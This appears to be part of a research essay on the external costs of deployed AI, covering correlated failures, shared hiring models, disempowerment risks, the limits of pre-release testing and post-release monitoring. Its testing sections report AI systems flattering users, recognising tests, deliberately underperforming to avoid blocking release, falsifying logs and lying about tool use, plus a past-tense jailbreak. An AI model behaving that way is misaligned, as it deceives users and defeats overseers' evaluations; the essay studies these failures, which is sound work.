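Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the typical variation, because a thousand firms form so many pairs. At r = 1, all 1,000 systems fail on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

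If each failure did the same damage regardless of the others, the average damage would be the same in every row. But people often cope with a few failures by relying on those who are unaffected. If other suppliers could take over the orders of up to 50 firms at once, they would practically never run out of capacity when failures are independent. At r = 1, 950 firms would have no cover on one day in 100, an average of 9.5 uncovered failures per day. A firm that joins the most popular supplier makes cover harder for everyone else to find, and the price it pays doesn't reflect that harm. The firm also can't discover r by testing its own system.

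A case from ordinary software shows the mechanism. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments, so the failure affected many people who had never heard of CrowdStrike. The company withdrew the update in little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. If the update had gone to 1% of customers first, it would have crashed far fewer computers.

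The same arrangement also speeds up repairs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer without any of them installing anything. A developer can keep much of this advantage by releasing routine changes in stages and only urgent fixes immediately.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Firms could also reduce r by using different models, but only if those models make errors on different inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

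Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement on its benchmark, where models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to tell which one. Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since it also gave weaker models' answers the same weight.

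*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. If their errors are of similar size, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation among human forecasters, but that figure comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions as the models. All forecasters also err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so a high correlation does not by itself prove that the models reason alike.

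The r in the variance formula concerns whether two systems fail at the same time, and none of these figures measures that. Kim and colleagues measure whether two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. Even unrelated models might give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes allowing for this by checking how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same question. Using several suppliers may still help a great deal with outages, because a broken server at one company doesn't stop another company's servers.

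### When every employer uses the same ranking

Shared software can affect outcomes even when nothing breaks. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that employers can be worse off when they all use the same hiring algorithm, even if it is better than each employer's own judgement.

Suppose two firms want to hire the one outstanding applicant among hundreds of ordinary ones, and each firm is equally likely to choose first. Each firm's human recruiter identifies her half the time, independently of the other's. A software ranking puts her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time.

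| Who uses the software | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only the first firm | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Both firms | 36% | 36% | 72% |

In one example, two firms can use the same software to rank job applicants. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both use it than when neither does. An applicant the software overlooks is then missed by both firms. A firm that adopts the software doesn't take into account the value to others of a second opinion.

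Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, scored by 20 language models. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates for every job, so exclusion is not always a mistake.

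A second simulation limited each firm to one hire, and the results were more favourable to a shared model. When firms shared one, applicants who received offers tended to get them from several firms and could take the job they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when firms had random preferences, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. A shared model therefore gives applicants less reason to send large numbers of machine-written letters.

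Of the language-model arrangements, one shared model gave employers the worst results. They got the best results from using the latest models of several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy made up for the lost variety. A rule that simply required firms to use different models could therefore lead to worse hiring.

### How moderate harms might add up

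Shared systems are one way in which a local problem can spread. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a broader one. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. Most writing about how AI could cause one imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh argues that it could also come about through accumulation:

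1. AI causes many disruptions, each of which is serious locally but survivable.
2. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust.
3. Once society is fragile enough, a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another.
4. The resulting collapse is irreversible.

Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. The shock in the third step could be a correlated failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that essential institutions may come to depend on the same models, so their failures may not stay isolated.

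Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different route, which needs no collapse. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
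3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one system can cause drift in another. For example, a rich industry can buy political influence and use it to become richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions.

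People could lose influence in this way even while the economy grew and every AI system did what its owner asked, so no test of a single product would reveal the loss. A company that replaces its staff counts the wages it saves but not the small reduction in what workers in general can demand. If the six claims are true, the loss of human influence is an externality, and each company has the same reason to ignore it.

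The second claim has the best historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less answerable to them. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. The third claim depends on AI replacing people on a scale that has not yet occurred. The US payroll records show no widespread job losses.

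### Whether societies adapt faster than harms spread

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people also notice harm and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. He also doubts that one process would play out the same way everywhere, because countries have different institutions. He isn't entirely reassured, because the conflict over AI could itself be severely disruptive.

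The dispute turns on two quantities: how quickly societies repair harm, and how much each harm adds to others. Suppose there are two kinds of harm, such as lost income and distrust of the news, and each grows by one new unit a year. Society repairs a share d of each harm every year, while each harm also adds a share c of its own level to the other. If d is greater than c, both harms settle at

1/(d − c)

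If society repairs half of each harm every year, the results are:

| Share that each harm adds to the other (c) | Long-run level of each harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 units |
| 25% | 4 units |
| 40% | 10 units |
| 50% | Grows by 1 unit a year without limit |
| 60% | Eventually grows by about 10% a year |

If the harms don't affect one another, they never exceed two units, however long they continue. A long list of AI harms is therefore not evidence that they will accumulate into a catastrophe. Someone predicting a catastrophe also has to show that the harms make one another worse faster than people repair them.

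Neither share is likely to stay constant. Jedlička's argument implies that d will rise as things get worse, because more people will resist. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will fall, because a strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the workers, and a government with automated police could suppress protests more easily. They also argue that countries that hold back may lose ground economically to those that don't.

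Some repair has already begun. The US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications, Wikipedia made machine-written articles easier to delete, and X restricted Grok's images after a public outcry. But some repairs only move the burden. For example, curl shifted some of its burden to users by handling minor flaws in public. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same on a larger scale. If governments taxed AI profits to support displaced workers, people would keep their incomes but become more dependent on governments, which would need them less.

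The evidence for coupling, in which harm in one area increases harm in another, is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both policy and public opinion. This shows that economic power can spread harm into politics and culture. It also shows that societies can recover, since many governments later restricted tobacco advertising and smoking fell, though only after a great many deaths. For AI, there are plausible links, such as Wikipedia losing readers to AI answers and then recruiting fewer editors, but no one has measured how strong they are.

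Even strong coupling would not by itself establish an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. People live in many places under different conditions, and some could survive or rebuild after a disaster that destroyed most institutions. Disagreements about the steps also produce larger disagreements about the outcome. If each of Kasirzadeh's four steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 66% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the sequence has about a 6% chance.

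Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would make society fragile enough to collapse, so her hypothesis is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These would indicate how far AI had replaced people, but not whether the harms were making one another worse. To learn that, researchers would have to track whether a change in one area, such as corporate automation, leads to later changes in another, such as lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues list this as future work.

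## Why tests before release miss these costs

Months before the flood of images around New Year, any tester could have found that Grok would undress a woman in a photo on request. Testing could not have predicted how many women's pictures it would alter, because that depended on Musk's bikini picture and on users copying one another.

Tests before release miss costs for two reasons. Some costs come from things the product already does, and a better test would reveal them. Others don't exist until users, attackers or competitors respond to the product, so no test of the product alone can measure them. A developer can only make an informed guess about these later costs, then look at what happens after release.

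### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Testers often choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail. This is a good way to find its worst behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that behaviour will occur, because most users never send such prompts. The results can even be wrong about whether a problem will grow or shrink. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares test results for several OpenAI models with their behaviour in real use. One of OpenAI's tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the prompts about violent wrongdoing, against 1.8% for GPT-5, which suggested that the problem would grow. After release, the rate fell from 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies to 19.7.

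Safety scores also depend on the format of the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked models the same questions with and without answer choices, and the scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the measurement rather than a change in how safe the models were. But if a developer reports only one of the two scores, readers can't see that the format affected it.

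### A model without its product

Many tests score the bare model's reply to a prompt. They leave out the tools, the memory and whatever has built up in the user's account. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, followed her instruction in a small trial inbox but not in her full one.

Gringras also measured how much the surrounding software affects safety scores. Six models answered four sets of safety questions directly, and then through three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. On average, two of the scaffolds lowered the scores by less than one point, and the third lowered them by 7.3 points. The third scaffold split each question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the list of possible answers.

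The averages don't show how much the models differed. On questions that test for flattery, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, a difference of 35.6 points. AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol couldn't measure this kind of interaction between model and system. These are test scores, though, not costs to anyone. Gringras also relied mainly on Opus 4.6 to build the testing software and asks for an independent team to repeat the study.

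Testers can't safely connect an unreleased agent to all the real accounts and systems its users will connect it to, because during the test it could cause the harms they want to predict, such as leaking data or damaging systems. If they use a fake mailbox instead, they may miss failures that only occur with a real one.

### The update that flattered everyone

Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

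The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

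- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do.
- Experienced staff tried the model by hand. Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style.

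OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI launched it because its test results were good.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model's replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching the model had been the wrong call.

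A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with more confidence, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. It also recorded only the user's opinion. If ChatGPT encouraged a man's anger at his sister, he might give the reply a thumbs-up, and the test would include no rating from her.

OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would block future launches over such problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. So the flattery can be fixed, at least for the next model. But OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage to someone asking whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking for a recipe, and no test of the model would have shown how many people were now asking for such personal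 advice.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour in tests and in real use, and asked it to tell them apart. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the tests in every conventional group, and mislabelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

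A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about being tested. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Its reasoning never mentioned this in the coding and maths tests, although the model could identify those just as easily when asked.

Training can make models think about tests more often. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the company's o3 model through part of its training, before any safety training. In tests of good behaviour, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training contained no such tests. A likely reason is that a model scores higher in training if it works out how its answers are graded.

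If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of oversight, tests will overstate how safe it is in use. The evidence for this is mixed. In several of the tests, o3 misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start, although its reasoning referred to oversight more often. Awareness can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one test, the released version of o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8% of runs after encountering information that a high score would block its release.

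Reading a model's reasoning may not show why it behaves well either. In a test that gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, later training cut falsification from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The problem therefore counts as fixable for now, but that could change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a priority and says it is unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise even well-designed tests.

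### When people respond to the product

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned against predicting the effects of a new policy from data gathered under the old one, because people adjust when the rules change. Suppose unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high, so a government tries to create jobs by letting inflation rise. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

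A new model can make a developer's predictions wrong in the same way. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 users each ask an assistant for an email to reschedule a meeting. Users who get an unusable draft give up, those who get a passable draft return with another routine request, and those who get an excellent draft return with something difficult, such as raising a concern about the team's direction. The newer of two models writes many more excellent drafts, so more of its users move on to harder requests.

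| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts for routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts for difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts in the second round | 75 | 65 |

The newer model is at least as good at both kinds of request, yet it produces ten fewer usable drafts in the second round. If it had received the older model's requests, it would have produced 79. The difference between the models therefore has two parts:

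65 − 75 = (79 − 75) + (65 − 79)

The first bracket, +4, is the improvement on identical requests, which is what a benchmark measures. The second, −14, is the effect of users making harder requests. An A/B test measures the sum, −10. Both measurements are correct, but someone relying on the benchmark would choose a different model from someone relying on the A/B test.

Users may well prefer the newer model, which writes 56 usable drafts of difficult emails where the older one writes 3. But it also writes 24 unusable drafts, compared with 7. If the assistant sends emails by itself, improving the model raises from 7 to 24 the number of people who receive a badly handled message about something sensitive.

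An A/B test can detect changes in user behavior that happen within days, but not those that take months. Attackers also have little reason to respond to a trial. For example, testers can count the package names that a coding assistant invents, but they can't count the attackers who will register those names, because registering them is worthwhile only once enough programmers use the assistant.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe how people respond to a new system by changing their habits, organisations by changing their rules, and other AI systems by learning to compete with it. They argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the sooner others change their behaviour and make those patterns useless. The argument is theoretical, and they accept that the effect may be small for weaker systems. They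 also argue that the kinds of response are predictable even if the details are not, so a developer can at least list who is likely to respond.

### One tool and fifty jobs

Even a long enough trial can mislead if the product affects people who don't have it. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 50 jobs, so each has a 5% chance. A trial gives 100 of them an AI tool that writes better applications and makes applying easier, so they send 30 applications each instead of 10. They win 10 of the jobs, and the other 900 applicants share the remaining 40.

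| | Nobody has the tool | 100 have it | All 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job with the tool | – | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a job without it | 5% | 4.4% | – |
| Applications that employers read | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Reading time at three minutes each | 500 hours | 600 hours | 1,500 hours |

In the trial, 10% of applicants with the tool get a job, compared with 4.4% of those without it, so the reported result is that the tool more than doubles an applicant's chances. That is true for each of the 100 users, but the five extra jobs they won came from the other applicants, an effect researchers call a spillover. When everyone has the tool, each applicant's chance returns to 5%, and employers spend three times as long reading applications. Applicants may save some writing time, which would be a benefit.

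To put this more generally, let y(1, a) be the chance of a job for someone with the tool when a share a of all applicants has it, and y(0, a) the chance for someone without it. The trial measures

y(1, 0.1) − y(0, 0.1) = 10% − 4.4% = 5.6 points

The effect of giving the tool to everyone is

y(1, 1) − y(0, 0) = 5% − 5% = 0

The trial's result equals the effect of full adoption only if one person's use doesn't change anyone else's outcome. That isn't true when people compete for a fixed number of jobs. Adding participants wouldn't help, because the trial correctly measures a different effect from that of full adoption.

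A later trial wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the tool keeps giving the same advantage, the last applicant without it has only about a 2.2% chance of a job. Users would still do better than non-users in the trial, and each applicant would still have good reason to use the tool. To detect the spillover, researchers would have to compare whole job markets with and without the tool, which means releasing it to everyone in some of those markets.

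In reality, the number of jobs might change, and employers would eventually stop reading 30,000 applications. Trivedi and colleagues expect recruiters to revise their criteria once software enters hiring, and applicants to rewrite their CVs in turn. Galdin and Silbert saw a similar response on Freelancer.com, where employers came to give less weight to well-tailored proposals.

### Replaying real conversations

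OpenAI has an impressive answer to the problem of unrepresentative tests, which it calls deployment simulation. Instead of inventing prompts, Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model and let the new model answer them:

1. They draw a random sample of real conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
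3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

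The last step is rare in AI testing. A benchmark score doesn't predict anything in particular, so it can't turn out to be wrong the way a forecast can. The simulated conversations also give the new model few signs that it is being tested, because the user's messages are real. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. For three of the models, they compared forecasts with results in hindsight. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They did so after the model's release because they had improved the method in the meantime.

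The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less frequent. Where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts got it right in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead narrowed to 20 of 27 cases against 16.

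The forecasts also came close to the actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so repeating last year's rates could also produce a high correlation.

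Williams and colleagues tested that possibility. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate had not changed from the previous model, though it did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of its successes and failures.

| Cases per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
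| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold. The forecast for emotional reliance, which matters more to the people around the user, was only about three times too low, but it predicted a slight fall when the rate more than doubled.

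OpenAI stresses that the simulation was a more accurate predictor than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these cases, but nobody can identify them before the release. Selecting them afterwards also favours the simulation, because assuming no change necessarily predicts badly when the change is large.

The worst errors arose mostly because the simulated setting differed from the real product, and engineers can make the simulation more realistic. Williams and colleagues have since worked on the hardest part to simulate, the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given the company's coding agent and had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, when a model compared each imitation with a real record, it mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This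 rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original files and past responses.

### What the replay leaves out

The main study covers ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. Because it also excludes requests from other companies' software, it provides no direct evidence about products that those companies build on OpenAI's models, such as an assistant with permission to send emails. It cannot detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

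The method also can't show what people would have written to the new model, because it only tests how that model would reply to what they wrote to the old one. In Li's example, it would find the improvement of 4 and miss the loss of 14. In practice, this has mattered less than one might expect. If the simulated setting had matched the real one perfectly, using the old conversations would have put the forecasts for GPT-5.4 off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from its predecessor, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in what models can do.

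None of the 20 categories covers costs to third parties. They all describe something wrong with the model's reply or its reasoning. A polite, accurate email that wastes a minute of a stranger's time counts as a success, and so does a job application that pushes someone else's down the pile. Graders could look for some harms to third parties, such as a reply that reveals someone's address. But because nothing is wrong with the email itself, they couldn't find the wasted minute by reading one conversation.

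### A version for outsiders

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so they can't check its forecasts or make their own in the same way. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They sampled about 100,000 conversations and had newer models write the last reply in each.

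The public conversations were two to three years old, and about two thirds of them contained no more than two messages from the user. The forecasts based on them were still typically within a factor of three of the real rates. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When two models were compared using the public data, the one that would behave better in real use was correctly identified 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

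The method did much worse on the behaviours most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to roughly predict how a chatbot will behave, but not what an agent will do with someone's mailbox. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check newer public collections against their private data, which they could do without publishing anyone's conversations.

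### Testing where people will use it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap" and gives three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

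Better tests could catch both of those failures. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure, because companies have too little reason to spend money on reducing it. The same problem affects testing, since a developer gains little from paying to measure other people's losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most assessments still examine isolated models, and that few involve a representative number of people.

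*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI product's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To measure second-order effects, the paper proposes field tests, in which ordinary users work with the system in its real setting, and red teaming that takes account of that setting.

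*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) focuses on deciding what to measure. In its example, a railway company wants software to rank job applicants. Before choosing a test, the company would ask managers, recruiters and the people affected what could go well or badly. They might ask whether the tool creates extra work for staff, whether staff rely on it too much, whether it shifts blame onto junior employees, and who takes on new risks. Each concern then becomes something an evaluator can observe. For instance, recruiters short of time may simply pick the applicants at the top of the list, which a test of the ranking alone would not reveal.

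The railway company is hypothetical, and neither proposal comes with evidence that it finds more harm than ordinary testing. Both would probably have helped with the flattery, because someone would have asked how the model affected upset users. A field test at one railway could also show whether its recruiters stop reading after the tenth name, but not what happens to applicants ranked eleventh if every other employer in the region buys the same software.

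## Finding the costs after release

If the same software ranks an applicant eleventh at every employer in her region, she knows only that nobody has invited her to an interview. Each employer knows how its own recruiters used the ranking, but not that the others didn't interview her either. The developer may have a log of the prompt containing her CV, but it won't learn whether she found a job. Only someone who compared applications across employers could see the pattern, and they might not know which employers used the software.

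### Prompts in one place, harm in another

The evidence of an external cost is often split among several parties. The developer has the prompt and the output but seldom hears about the harm. The deployer knows what the system had permission to do and what it did. The person harmed knows what she lost, but seldom which model was involved. Economic statistics can show a total, such as how many young people have jobs, without showing how much of a change in that total AI caused.

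In health care, too, the information needed to find these costs is split between organisations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes developers watching for drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves, while the organisations that adopt a medical tool check whether it is safe in clinical work. Tracing the tool's effects on patients' health would require joining records that different organisations keep separately.

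Some of the best records come from those who bear the costs. The maintainers of curl counted false security reports, and the Wikimedia Foundation measured its extra traffic, but neither could tell exactly how much of this came from AI. People who lose a minute to a machine-written email don't record it.

### What the US standards institute found

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) started from 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and extended their reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to an email assistant.

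| Kind of monitoring | Example for an email assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are its summaries still accurate after an update? |
| Operational | Does it stay available when many people use it? |
| Human factors | Do users understand what it will send? |
| Security | Can a stranger's email hijack it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it leave people better off overall? |

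Rao and colleagues group the shared obstacles under five headings: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility, rapid change, weak incentives, and too little money and expertise. They collected expert opinion, so they can't say how common each obstacle is.

Poor visibility matters most when AI harms outsiders. Developers often don't know how a deployer uses their model unless the deployer tells them. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may also have promised business customers not to share them. If each AI agent had an identifier, someone who received a harmful message could report the agent that sent it. But the time and details of the agent's actions might then reveal who was using it.

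Workshop participants complained that developers and deployers have little incentive to worry about the people their products harm or to report incidents. A company that looks for such harm may find evidence against itself.

The survey covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. Rao and colleagues leave out social indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models to keep the task manageable. That is reasonable, but many externalities, such as effects on junior hiring, show up only in those broader measures. The survey's category of large-scale impacts covers only some of these, and one quotation used to illustrate it is an unanswered question: "What externalities from use can be monitored effectively at [or] by the system?"

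### Five methods and their blind spots

| Method | Could find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of usage | A surge of requests to undress women in photos | What happened to the women |
| Incident databases | A death that leads to a lawsuit | A minute lost by each of a million readers |
| Field studies | Recruiters who stop reading after the tenth name | Effects outside the workplaces studied |
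| Audits of systems in use | A hiring tool that rejects one group more often | Harm that the auditors had no reason to measure |
| Staged release | An agent that deletes files on its first day | A habit that takes months to form |

Anthropic's Clio is a tool for analysing usage while protecting users' privacy. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes, it works in four main steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for instance by what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
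2. Clio groups similar conversations.
3. It discards groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model checks the summary of each remaining group for personal information.

The paper argues that someone could still extract private information from the results. Discarding small groups to protect privacy can also hide rare harms. If an assistant leaked 40 people's addresses in 40 similar conversations, that group would disappear from the results. As Rao and colleagues note, Clio's creators also acknowledge that it can't establish what users intend or observe the full effects on society.

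Averages can also hide harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that longer sessions could mean healthy interest among adults but dependency among adolescents. Suppose 5% of users are adolescents, and their average session doubles from 20 to 40 minutes while everyone else's stays at 20. The overall average rises by only one minute. Separate figures for each age group would show the change, but the developer would first have to find out how old its users are.

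*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers have a duty to look for harms that users can't recognise themselves. It also concedes that watching users closely enough to find these harms gives the developer more power over them.

### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as a product:

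reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose reports of harm triple in a year. If use doubled and the share of harms reported rose by half, harm per use did not change, because 2 × 1.5 = 3, but total harm doubled. If use doubled and the share reported stayed the same, harm per use rose by half.

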